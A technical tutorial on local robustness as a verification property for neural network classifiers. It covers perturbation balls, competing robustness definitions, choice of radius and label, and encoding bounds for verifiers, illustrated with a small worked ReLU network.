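# Local robustness as a verification property for classifiers: writing the perturbation bounds and the class margin, and what a proof covers

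## What a local robustness claim says

A classifier is locally robust at a chosen input if it gives the same class to every input within a stated distance of that input. The distance is usually small, for instance a slight change of brightness in each pixel of a photograph, and the idea is that such a slight change should not alter the class. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, call local robustness the most widely studied property in neural network verification, which tries to prove statements about networks instead of testing them on examples.

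Local robustness is a modest property to aim for. With an ordinary program, one can sometimes prove that the code computes exactly the mathematical function it should. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that this is hopeless for a network that recognises cats, because nobody can write down the function "recognises cats" (which is why people train a network for the job). But people can write down some of the behaviour they want from any decent classifier, and robustness is generic enough to fit almost every task.

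### The classifier as a function

For the purposes of a proof, a classifier is a function f that takes n real numbers and returns m real numbers. The inputs are features, such as the brightness of each pixel. The outputs are raw scores called logits, one for each class. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit, or the argmax. Many networks then apply softmax, which gives class c the value e^(y_c) / Σ_j e^(y_j), where y_c is the logit of class c. These values sum to one and look like probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the predicted class, and a claim about that class can be written using only the logits.

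The running example is a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and three classes, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Its middle layer has two units that use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y0 = 2·h1 + h2
y1 = h1 + h2 + 0.2
y2 = 2·h2
```

At the input (0.9, 0.4), the middle units have the values h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.3. The logits are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.6, so the network predicts class 0, but not confidently, since softmax gives the three classes about 45%, 33% and 22%. The robustness claim is made around this input, which is called the reference input and written x0. The symbol x0 stands for a whole input, while x1 and x2 are single features. Class 0 is the reference label, the class that must keep the highest logit for the claim to hold.

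### Adversarial examples

Interest in the property goes back to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can alter the output of an accurate image classifier. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of neural networks, shows the effect on a handwritten digit. A network classifies the digit as a 0 with high confidence, but classifies it as a 5 after a faint pattern is added, even though a person would still see a 0.

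Such inputs are known as adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes the changes behind them as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and attributes adversarial examples to the largely linear way networks behave. A linear score adds up its inputs, so many tiny changes, each in the harmful direction, can add up to a large one. In the running example, lowering x1 by 0.1 and raising x2 by 0.1 reduces x1 − x2, on which h1 depends, by 0.2. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 features that can all change at once.

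Researchers have worked on the problem for more than a decade, but Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) call it unresolved in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. Cordeiro and colleagues also argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, since the property concerns inputs that appear in no data set, so someone has to state it separately.

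### The claim

A local robustness claim requires a measure of distance. The l-infinity distance between inputs x and x0 is the largest difference in any single feature, max_i |x_i − x0_i|. The perturbation ball of radius ε is the set of all inputs whose l-infinity distance from x0 is at most ε. All features can change at once, each by up to ε, so with two features the ball is a square.

With c for the reference label and f_c for its logit, the local robustness claim is:

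```
for all x with max_i |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε:
    f_c(x) > f_j(x)   for every class j other than c
```

Verification texts call the condition on the inputs the precondition and the condition on the outputs the postcondition. In Albarghouthi's example, x0 is a greyscale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the precondition is that each pixel value in the input differs from the corresponding value in x0 by at most 0.1.

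The network, x0, c and ε are all part of the claim, so changing any one of them makes a different claim that needs its own proof. A network that is robust around one photograph can easily be fragile around another. Definitions of c also differ. Vorobyov and Ilyushin use the correct class of x0, whereas Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, use the class the network predicts for x0. The two definitions give the same c whenever the network classifies x0 correctly.

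A counterexample is an input inside the ball where the reference label does not have the highest logit. Suppose the radius in the running example is 0.16. The input (0.74, 0.56) then lies in the ball, at a corner. There h1 = 0.18 and h2 = 0.30, and the logits are 0.66, 0.68 and 0.60. Class 1 wins by 0.02, so the claim at radius 0.16 is false.

### Why testing cannot settle it

Testing can refute a "for all" claim by finding one counterexample, but it cannot confirm the claim, because each test covers a single point and the ball has infinitely many.

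This is a practical problem as well as a logical one. In the running example at radius 0.16, the misclassified inputs fill a triangle in one corner, about 1/416 of the allowed area (counting only inputs between 0 and 1). A tester who draws 100 random points from that area has a 79% chance of missing the triangle, and would then reasonably report finding no errors.

Random testing becomes a worse substitute for proof as the number of features grows. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks on pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs. When they drew random points from balls around the images, between 98% and 100% of the points satisfied the property, depending on which version of robustness they used. They then used the verifier Marabou to check the claim for whole balls of radius 0.1. For networks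 with ordinary training, it held for the balls around 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the traffic signs. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the networks had to be shrunk for Marabou and the properties were not identical. But both results can be true, because a single bad point makes the claim false for a whole ball, even if nearly every other point in it satisfies the property.

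Adversarial attacks follow the network's gradients towards a wrong answer, which finds many more counterexamples than testing inputs at random. But Afzal and colleagues stress that when an attack finds no counterexample, this does not guarantee that none exists.

### What a verifier does instead

A proof has to cover all the inputs in one argument. This is sometimes easy, as in the running example with a radius of 0.1. Everywhere in the ball, x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at most 0.5, so h1 is at least 0.3. The logit of class 0 exceeds that of class 1 by h1 − 0.2, which is at least 0.1. A similar calculation shows that the logit of class 0 exceeds that of class 2 by at least 0.3. These bounds prove the claim at radius 0.1 without testing any individual points.

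A verifier is a program that looks for such arguments on networks far too large to treat by hand. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe, it usually checks whether any input in the ball violates the postcondition. If it establishes that there is none, the answer is "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the original claim is proved. If it finds one, the answer is "sat" and that input is a counterexample to the claim. It can also return "unknown" if it runs out of time or precision.

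A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the claim. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they use rough, conservative bounds. For example, a verifier might compute a separate range for each logit. In the running example at radius 0.1, y0 can be as low as 0.9 and y1 as high as 1.2, though never at the same input. Because the ranges overlap, this verifier returns "unknown" even though the claim is true.

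Completeness is expensive. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time of every known complete method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. (Readers of Albarghouthi will also find "sound" and "complete" applied to the formulas that stand in for a network inside a verifier. There, a sound formula leaves out none of the network's behaviour and a complete one adds none. The senses are related, but they are not the same.)

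### Four definitions of robustness

"Robustness" has several meanings, and proving one often doesn't prove another. Casadio and colleagues distinguish four. All four start with "for all x in the ball" but differ in what they require of the output. In the table, p_c(x) is the softmax probability of the reference label, and double bars denote a distance.

| Definition | Requirement on every x in the ball | Extra number to choose |
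|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | argmax f(x) = c | none |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ δ | δ, the largest allowed change in the output |
| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖f(x) − f(x0)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x0‖ | L, the largest allowed ratio of output change to input change |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | p_c(x) ≥ η | η, the lowest allowed probability |

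Classification robustness is the local robustness claim of the previous pages, and the subject from here on.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness. Since ‖x − x0‖ is at most ε inside the ball, LR(ε, L) implies SR(ε, εL). In the running example, with distance measured by the largest single change, no logit changes by more than four times the largest feature change anywhere in the ball of radius 0.1. This is LR(0.1, 4), which implies SR(0.1, 0.4). The reverse fails because SR allows the output to change by the full δ even very close to x0, where LR permits almost no change. Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy SR but do not satisfy LR for any L. That is true of functions in general, but a ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it always satisfies LR for some finite L, though that L may be enormous.

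Strong classification robustness (SCR) implies classification robustness (CR) when η is above 0.5, since a class with more than half of the probability must have the highest probability. Casadio and colleagues note that the implication no longer holds when η is 0.5 or below. For example, a class can have 40% of the probability while another has 45%. CR does not imply SCR either. In the running example, class 0 has the highest probability throughout the ball of radius 0.1, but it has only 45% at x0, so SCR with the customary η of 0.52 fails even without a perturbation. SCR is mainly meant for training, because a probability has a gradient to train against and the argmax rule does not.

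Between the two pairs there is no implication in either direction. Casadio and colleagues illustrate this with a blurry digit that a network takes for a 7 with a probability of 51%. If a small change lowers that to 49% and the answer flips to 9, CR has failed, though the output has barely moved and SR can hold. If the change raises it to 91%, CR holds and SR may well fail. (There is an exception when one picks δ to suit the input. The top two logits at x0 in the running example are 0.3 apart, so if no logit could move by as much as 0.15, class 0 would be safe. The actual bound of 0.4 settles nothing.)

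The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Networks trained for LR satisfied SR on 100% of the clothing images and 97% of the traffic signs, compared with 0.5% and 0% for networks with ordinary training. No network satisfied LR on any image, including the networks trained for it. Training for LR also raised the share of clothing images satisfying CR to 34%, which the theory does not predict, but the share of traffic signs rose only to 4.5%.

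Casadio and colleagues conclude that CR and SCR are best avoided because some inputs lie near the border between two classes, where the class ought to change. If two images with different labels are so close that their balls overlap, CR requires two different classes for each input in the overlap, which is impossible for any network. This is a fair objection to CR as a training goal for a whole data set, but a weaker one to a claim about a single, carefully chosen input.

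Afzal and colleagues define relaxed robustness, which allows a change of class if the network's confidence in the new class is below a threshold. The network classifies one of their images as a horse with 86% confidence and, after a change of at most 16/255 per pixel, as a deer with 24%. A standard verifier would report that the network is not robust on this image, but the relaxed claim holds with a threshold of 80%. Any network that satisfies CR also satisfies the relaxed version, so a proof of CR is the stronger result when one can be obtained. CR is also the easiest of these properties to interpret, as Casadio and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no second number to choose. And if the surrounding system uses only the predicted class, a jump in confidence from 51% to 91% doesn't change what it does.

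## Choosing the reference input, the label and the radius

A verifier takes the reference input, the label and the radius as given. It does not check whether they are good choices, so a proof can be correct but useless if someone chooses them badly.

### Which inputs to verify

Researchers mostly draw reference inputs at random from a test set. These inputs come with labels, and a random sample gives an estimate of how many others in the set would pass. But people have usually tidied the data. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note that the handwritten digits in MNIST are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Shifting such a digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which changes individual features by nearly 1 and puts the shifted digit far outside any ball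 that people normally verify. Scanned forms will contain many digits shifted like this.

Inputs logged from the system in use are closer to those it will receive next, but someone has to label them, and most are ordinary cases. A car's camera records thousands of clear road signs for every one half covered in snow, so if the snowy sign is the one that matters, an engineer has to pick it by hand. The engineer can use hand-picked inputs to check whether the network is robust where a mistake would do serious harm, but not to estimate how often it is robust in use, because they aren't a random sample.

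Wherever x0 comes from, people should agree on its class, and it should not lie close to a border between classes. Casadio and colleagues think data sets with a single label per input usually meet this condition. There is some support for this in MNIST. When Tramèr and colleagues showed human raters 100 unmodified digits, all the raters agreed on the label for 98, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

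### The true label and the predicted label

Both ways of choosing c are widely used. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, and *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) set c to the true label of x0. *DualApp* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set c to the class the network predicts for x0.

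The choice between the true label and the predicted label matters when the network misclassifies x0. Suppose the true label of the running example's input, (0.9, 0.4), is class 1. With the true label, the claim is that class 1 has the highest logit throughout the ball. This fails at x0 itself, where class 1 scores 1.0 and class 0 scores 1.3, so the claim is false at every radius, including zero. With the predicted label, the claim is about class 0, and the proof at radius 0.1 still holds even though the network misclassifies x0.

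If the property uses the true label, running the network once on a misclassified x0 already gives a counterexample, so there is no point in sending it to a verifier. If the property uses the predicted label, a proof for a misclassified x0 shows that the error is stable, meaning that every input within the radius gets the same wrong class. This can be worth knowing, because a second reading within that radius won't expose the mistake.

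There is also a third possibility, which is closer to what people actually want. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort definitions of an adversarial example by what they compare the network's new prediction with. Turned into robustness claims, their definitions look like this:

| Their name | The class at every x in the ball must equal | If the network misclassifies x0 | Labels needed |
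|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the network's class at x0 | the claim can still hold | none |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of x0 | the claim is false at every radius | one, for x0 |
| Error region | the true label of x | the claim is false at every radius | one for every input in the ball |

Only the error-region definition requires the network to be correct everywhere in the ball, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it for general use. They also show that the definitions can give significantly different measures of robustness for a simple family of classification problems on bit strings. However, nobody has labels for infinitely many inputs, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) rejects the error-region definition for this reason, as typically impossible to measure.

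If the true label is the same throughout the ball, the corrupted-instance and error-region versions are equivalent. If the network also classifies x0 correctly, all three versions are equivalent. Checking that x0 is classified correctly takes one run of the network and the true label of x0. Whether the true label stays the same throughout the ball is a judgement about the radius that a verifier cannot check, so it has to be assumed.

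For a safety claim, the true label is the better choice wherever it is available. The predicted label suits unlabelled operational data, provided that someone reports the network's accuracy separately. Casadio and colleagues prefer the network's own output in training because a penalty based on the true label also applies to a network that is robust but wrong, which mixes up robustness with accuracy.

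### Where the customary radii come from

All the radii here assume features scaled to run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps. This is the usual radius for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised it, along with 0.3 for MNIST, in a 2017 paper on training networks to resist attacks. Work on proofs often uses 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 or 1/255 on colour images, because robustness is easier to prove over smaller balls.

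These radii are meant to be too small to change what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues describe the distance bound as a simplification that researchers adopted to make progress, in place of the real requirement that the network agree with people. MNIST allows a much larger radius than photographs do because its pixel values for ink and paper are far apart, and photographs have no such gap. At a radius of 0.3, a pixel that started at 1 stays at 0.7 or above and one that started at 0 stays at 0.3 or below, so a network can recover the original digit by rounding.

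The value 1/255 is better justified than the others. Rounding to the nearest whole number changes a brightness by at most half a step, so a ball of radius 1/255, which is a full step, contains every rounding error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued similarly in 2014 that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its inputs.

A customary radius is useful because two verifiers or two networks can only be compared at the same radius. But some published radii were chosen only to make the test problems hard. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) searched between 0 and 16/255 for a separate radius for each image, raising it when a verifier proved the claim and lowering it when the verifier found a violation. This produced 690 suitably hard problems. That is a sensible way to test a verifier, but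 those radii should not be read as safety requirements.

### Deriving the radius from the application

For a real system, it is natural to set the radius to the measurement error of the equipment that produces the inputs. Suppose the two features of the running example come from instruments accurate to within 0.05. The natural radius is then 0.05, and the proof at radius 0.1 covers it, so measurement error cannot change the class. If the instruments were accurate only to within 0.2, the robustness claim at that radius would be false. The system would then need better instruments or a better network, because a proof at a smaller ε would not cover the full measurement error.

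Choosing a radius is harder for random noise than for a stated tolerance, because noise usually has no hard limit. If the noise is normally distributed and independent in each pixel, a radius of three standard deviations contains 99.7% of the changes to any one pixel. But a noisy 28 by 28 image lies in the ball only if all 784 pixels stay within the radius, which happens about 12% of the time. To contain 99% of the noisy images, the radius has to be about 4.4 standard deviations.

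One can also object that a worst-case claim is the wrong tool for noise. Mangal (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argues that inputs in the real world do not come from an adversary, and that the usual definitions are too strong for practical networks to satisfy. The proposed alternative asks for robustness with at least a stated probability over the inputs that the network will meet. This is a reasonable trade for a system that faces only noise, though someone then has to know the distribution of those inputs. It is a poor trade against an attacker, who will look for exactly the rare inputs that a probability leaves out. (An attacker is not bound by an instrument's tolerance either, so in that setting even a well-derived radius covers only part of the threat.)

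### When the ball is too large

A large ball can contain inputs that people would put in a different class from x0. Let d be the distance from x0 to the nearest such input:

```
d = min { max_i |x_i − x0_i| : people put x in a class other than c }
```

If ε is at least d, the network can satisfy the claim only by misclassifying that input.

In the running example, suppose that people put an input in class 0 when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.26, and in class 1 otherwise. The difference at x0 is 0.5, and a perturbation of size ε can reduce it by 2ε, so d is 0.12. The claim at radius 0.14 is true, and a verifier can prove it. But at the corner (0.76, 0.54) the difference is only 0.22, so people would choose class 1, while the network chooses class 0, as the claim requires.

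Keeping ε below d removes the contradiction, but may exclude harmless changes. Brightening a whole photograph, for example, can move every pixel further than d without changing what it shows. A better measure of distance would be hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could classify an input by finding its nearest labelled example.

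They then tested how often label changes occur inside the balls used for MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original towards it within the limit ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original.

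| Who made the changes | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 21% | 37% |
| Researcher, by hand | 26% | 88% |

These are lower bounds, since a person can fail to find a label-changing input even when the ball contains one. A person trying to change the digit mostly failed at 0.3, so that radius is debatable, but 0.4 is hard to defend.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a 2019 network with a proved accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the human raters' label only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the raters' label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it concerns the original labels, which are no longer right for many of these inputs.

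Training for robustness made this worse. At ε = 0.3, on the digits that people labelled differently after the change, an ordinary network matched the raters' label in 33% of cases, and a network trained against attacks of that size matched it in none. The set of digits is small, but agreement with the raters fell steadily as the training radius increased across the range tested. Tramèr and colleagues found some harm even with training radii below 0.1, so a cautious choice of radius reduces the problem without removing it.

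MNIST is a simple data set, and the figures do not carry over directly to photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite other experiments in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and 16/255 was enough to make a cat resemble a patterned shower curtain. The customary 8/255 is well below both, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that even at this radius the original label no longer suited about 10% of attacked images. Their estimate, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, comes from a small study in which people classified attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network.

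Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an unusually robust network, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that mislead people as well. An attack on an ordinary network might produce fewer such images. But a ball contains the same images whichever network someone attacks, including those that change the label. If their estimate is right, a network proved robust on much more than 90% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would have to make mistakes that people would not. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that attacks should produce only images that still fit their label. The equivalent for verification is to show people some of the most altered images in a ball before settling on its radius.

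### Violations that are not errors

A class change can be acceptable even in a small ball if x0 is ambiguous. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows an MNIST digit labelled 0 that looks rather like a 6. A verifier finds a nearby image that the network classifies as a 6 and reports a violation, but a person looking at the image would not call that classification a mistake.

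To estimate how common such false violations are, they ran the verifier αβ-CROWN on 1,000 random images from each data set, testing three MNIST networks at radii of 0.03 and 0.05 and three CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03. Ideally an expert would have judged every counterexample, but there were thousands, so they had other classifiers vote instead, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable if about 30% of these classifiers predicted it, so an image could have more than one acceptable label. A violation counted as false if the tested network's prediction for the counterexample was an acceptable label.

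The paper gives false-violation rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but these match the counts for only one network and radius in each data set. The counts for all the networks give rates of 5.7% of 3,320 counterexamples for MNIST and 3.4% of 2,231 for CIFAR-10.

When the researchers inspected the counterexamples for one MNIST network by hand, they found that 13 of the 48 violations the voting classifiers had called false were real, and that the vote had missed 44 false ones. By their count, 79 of the 695 violations were false, or 11.4% (the paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its own counts). A similar check on one CIFAR-10 network gave 5.7%. In both cases the vote missed more than half of the false violations, so the vote-based rates for all the networks are probably too low.

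Afzal and colleagues then changed the claim so that a counterexample's label had to fall outside a set of acceptable labels for x0, which the voting classifiers produced beforehand. On the same MNIST network at radius 0.03, this reduced the share of false violations to 3.2%, again judged by human inspection. They argue that the standard claim is too conservative, so that verifiers fail to certify networks an expert would trust. Their results give this only modest support, because the number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307. Most of the violations at these small radii were real errors, and the new claim mainly removed false violations from the list.

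### The robustness radius

Instead of fixing ε in advance, one can ask how large it could be. The robustness radius of x0 is the largest ε for which the claim holds or, more exactly, the value below which it always holds and above which it always fails. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define it from the other side, as the smallest distance at which violations begin:

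```
ε* = inf { ε ≥ 0 : some x with max_i |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε violates the claim }
```

In the running example, the smallest possible value of x1 − x2 within a ball of radius ε is 0.5 − 2ε. The logit of class 0 therefore exceeds that of class 1 by at least 0.3 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.15. Its lead over class 2 is at least 0.7 − 4ε, which reaches zero later, at ε = 0.175. The robustness radius is therefore 0.15, where classes 0 and 1 tie in one corner of the ball. A larger robustness radius is not always better. If people draw the line between the classes at a distance of 0.12, as in the previous example, a radius of 0.15 is too large, because the network still predicts class 0 beyond the point where the label should change.

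Nobody can do this by hand on a real network, so the usual method is binary search. This works because smaller balls lie inside larger ones, so a proof at one radius covers every smaller radius, and a violation at one radius rules out every larger one. The search keeps a lower bound, where a verifier has proved the claim, and an upper bound, where it has found a violation. Each step tests the midpoint, which then replaces one of the bounds. In the running example, the claim holds at 0.1 and fails at 0.16. The verifier proves the claim at 0.13 and 0.145, finds a violation at 0.1525, proves the claim at 0.14875, finds a violation at 0.150625, and proves the claim at 0.1496875. After these six queries, the radius lies between 0.1497 and 0.1506, an interval less than 0.001 wide.

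A counterexample can speed up the search. If a query at radius 0.2 returns the input (0.74, 0.56), the upper bound drops to 0.16, the input's distance from x0. An "unknown" result changes neither bound, so the search may have to stop with a wide interval.

A verifier normally solves each query from scratch, even when only the radius has changed. Elsaleh and colleagues reuse some of the work from earlier queries. Their verifier, a modified version of Marabou, divides a problem into cases according to whether each ReLU unit is active (passing on its input) or inactive (giving zero). When it finds a combination of cases that cannot contain a violation, it records that combination as a conflict. A conflict found in one ball also holds in any smaller ball around the same x0. In the running example at radius 0.2, x1 − x2 is at least 0.1, so the unit h1 cannot be inactive, and the same is true at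 radius 0.1. It isn't true at 0.3, where x1 − x2 can be negative. Binary search both raises and lowers the radius, so each query may reuse conflicts only from queries at larger radii.

They tested this on 1,000 MNIST test images and a fully connected network, searching for each radius to a precision of 0.001. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of searches that finished within the time limit from 160 to 185. More than four in five searches still failed to reach the required precision, even though the network is tiny by modern standards.

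When Afzal and colleagues tested the same network, αβ-CROWN found violations for 695 of 993 images at a radius of 0.03. Most of the images therefore have a robustness radius of at most 0.03, less than a third of the smaller customary value for MNIST.

Some tools report only the largest radius at which they proved robustness. With an incomplete verifier, this is only a lower bound on the robustness radius, and it can depend as much on the verifier as on the network. Wu and colleagues compared such bounds on networks that use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU. On one MNIST network, their own tool certified an average radius of 0.114 over 100 images and an older tool, RobustVerifier, certified 0.069, although the true robustness radii were the same in both cases.

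## Writing the perturbation ball as bounds on each feature

Most verifiers take the precondition of a robustness claim as a list of bounds, with a lowest and a highest value for each feature. The l-infinity ball fits this form exactly. The largest of several numbers is at most ε precisely when each of them is at most ε, so these four lines describe the same set of inputs:

```
max_i |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε
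|x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε              for every i
−ε ≤ x_i − x0_i ≤ ε           for every i
x0_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x0_i + ε     for every i
```

Such a set, with a lower and an upper bound on each feature and no other restriction, is a box. With d features it takes 2d bounds, which is 1,568 for an MNIST digit and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each). The running example needs only four. At a radius of 0.1 around (0.9, 0.4), they are:

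```
0.8 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.0
0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5
```

Every side of this box has length 2ε, though verifiers accept boxes with unequal sides too.

### Why most claims use l-infinity distance

Boxes suit verifiers because each feature can take any value in its range, whatever the others do. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum over the box, a verifier can move each feature to the worse end of its range and add up the results:

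```
min Σ w_i·x_i  =  Σ w_i·x0_i − ε·Σ |w_i|
```

The lower bound of 0.3 on h1 in the running example comes from this formula, as 0.5 − 0.1 × 2. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that this method gives the best possible bounds for a network's first layer. (In later layers the values depend on one another, and the method becomes too cautious.)

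They also measured how much tight input bounds speed up a verifier. On one MNIST network at radius 0.1, their verifier averaged 3.5 seconds per digit when it computed the ranges inside the network from the ball's bounds. The average rose to 58 seconds when it computed those ranges from the full range of 0 to 1 for every pixel and applied the ball only afterwards.

Other distances give balls that are harder to write down. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, so with two features the ball is a disc. If one feature moves by the full ε, no other can move at all, so the ball can't be written as separate bounds on each feature, and the condition that defines it is quadratic. The l0 distance is the number of features that have changed, regardless of how much.

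| Ball | Condition on x | For a 28 by 28 image |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, radius ε | x0_i − ε ≤ x_i ≤ x0_i + ε for every i | 1,568 linear bounds |
| l2, radius ε | Σ (x_i − x0_i)² ≤ ε² | one quadratic condition |
| l0, radius k | at most k features differ from x0 | about 2.4 trillion choices of pixels for k = 5 |

Verifiers built on linear arithmetic have trouble with quadratic conditions. The Vehicle tutorial warns that Marabou may be unable to verify a claim that uses Euclidean (l2) distance for this reason, and Tjeng and colleagues need a different kind of solver to handle l2. A quadratic condition can be written in VNN-LIB, the standard language for queries to verifiers, because the grammar that Roy, Antony and colleagues set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) includes multiplication, but a given verifier may still be unable to solve it.

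The l0 ball is a union of boxes. In a 784-pixel image, each choice of five pixels gives a box in which those five take any valid value and the other 779 stay fixed. There are 2.4 trillion such boxes, too many to check one at a time, but a proof for a box with 20 free pixels covers all 15,504 ways of choosing five from those 20. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that extends this idea. With five pixels free to change, it verified 87% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks, compared with 42.5% for the strongest earlier tool, and took 75 seconds on average.

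A proof for one kind of ball can also cover another. The corners of the l-infinity box lie at an l2 distance of ε√d from x0, so an l2 ball of that radius contains the whole box. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives an l2 radius of 1.739 for ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A proof for this l2 ball must establish much more than the l-infinity claim requires, because the ball also contains images in which three colour values have changed from 0 to 1.

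*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) reports that the vast majority of work on local robustness uses the l-infinity ball. The ball's convenience is probably a large part of the reason, but that is little evidence that the changes it allows are the ones a system will meet in use.

### Clipping to the valid range

If a pixel is close to white, the ball around it includes values above 1, which no image contains. The usual remedy is to clip the bounds:

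```
lower_i = max(0, x0_i − ε)
upper_i = min(1, x0_i + ε)
```

Tjeng and colleagues state their robustness claim over the inputs that are both in the ball and valid. Vehicle's tutorial does the same with a separate condition that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.

Clipping can change whether the robustness claim is true. Take a classifier with one feature and two classes, where the margin (the reference label's logit minus the other class's logit) is 1.05 − x. Let x0 be 1.0 and ε be 0.1. Without clipping, x can be as high as 1.1, where the margin is −0.05, so the claim is false. If clipping limits x to at most 1.0, the margin is at least 0.05 and the claim is true.

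In the running example, clipping starts to matter once the radius exceeds 0.1, since x1 is already 0.9. At a radius of 0.2 the bounds are:

```
0.7 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.0     (1.1 before clipping)
0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6
```

Clipping does not change the answer here. The claim is false at this radius because at the corner (0.7, 0.6) class 0 scores 0.5 and the other two classes score 0.6. Clipping removes only inputs at the other end of the range of x1, so this corner remains.

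Forgetting to clip the box makes it too large, but a proof over the larger box still holds for the clipped one. Any counterexample needs checking, because it may have a feature outside the valid range. Clipping also makes verification easier, especially on MNIST, where it removes almost half the range of nearly every pixel.

Published templates differ on clipping. DNNV's *Examples*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that runs several verifiers, gives a local robustness property without it. The property also uses strict inequalities (x − ε < x_ < x + ε), which exclude the surface of the ball. In the running example at radius 0.15, strict bounds exclude the corner (0.75, 0.55), where classes 0 and 1 tie, so the robustness claim becomes true. The template's default radius is 1.0, which includes nearly every possible image when features lie between 0 and 1. Anyone who copies the template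 therefore has to set the radius.

### Units

A radius of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Both scales are used, sometimes side by side. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems in a yearly contest between verifiers. The traffic-sign problems use radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which make sense only on the scale from 0 to 255, while another set of image problems uses 1/255.

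If someone writes a radius of 8 for a network that takes values from 0 to 1, the clipped box contains every possible image. The verifier will almost certainly find a violation, and the mistake soon comes to light. Writing 8/255 for a network that takes values from 0 to 255 is more dangerous because the mistake can go unnoticed. That radius is about a thirtieth of one grey level, so the box contains no stored image except x0. A verifier will usually prove the claim over such a tiny box, and its output won't show that the radius was wrong.

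### Normalisation

Many networks do not receive pixel values between 0 and 1 either. Before the network runs, the surrounding program subtracts a mean μ from each value and divides by a standard deviation σ. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, therefore treat an image classifier as two parts, a normaliser and a network. The robustness claim concerns both parts together, but a verifier often gets only the network, and then the bounds must go through the same normalisation as the images:

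```
lower_i → (lower_i − μ) / σ
upper_i → (upper_i − μ) / σ
```

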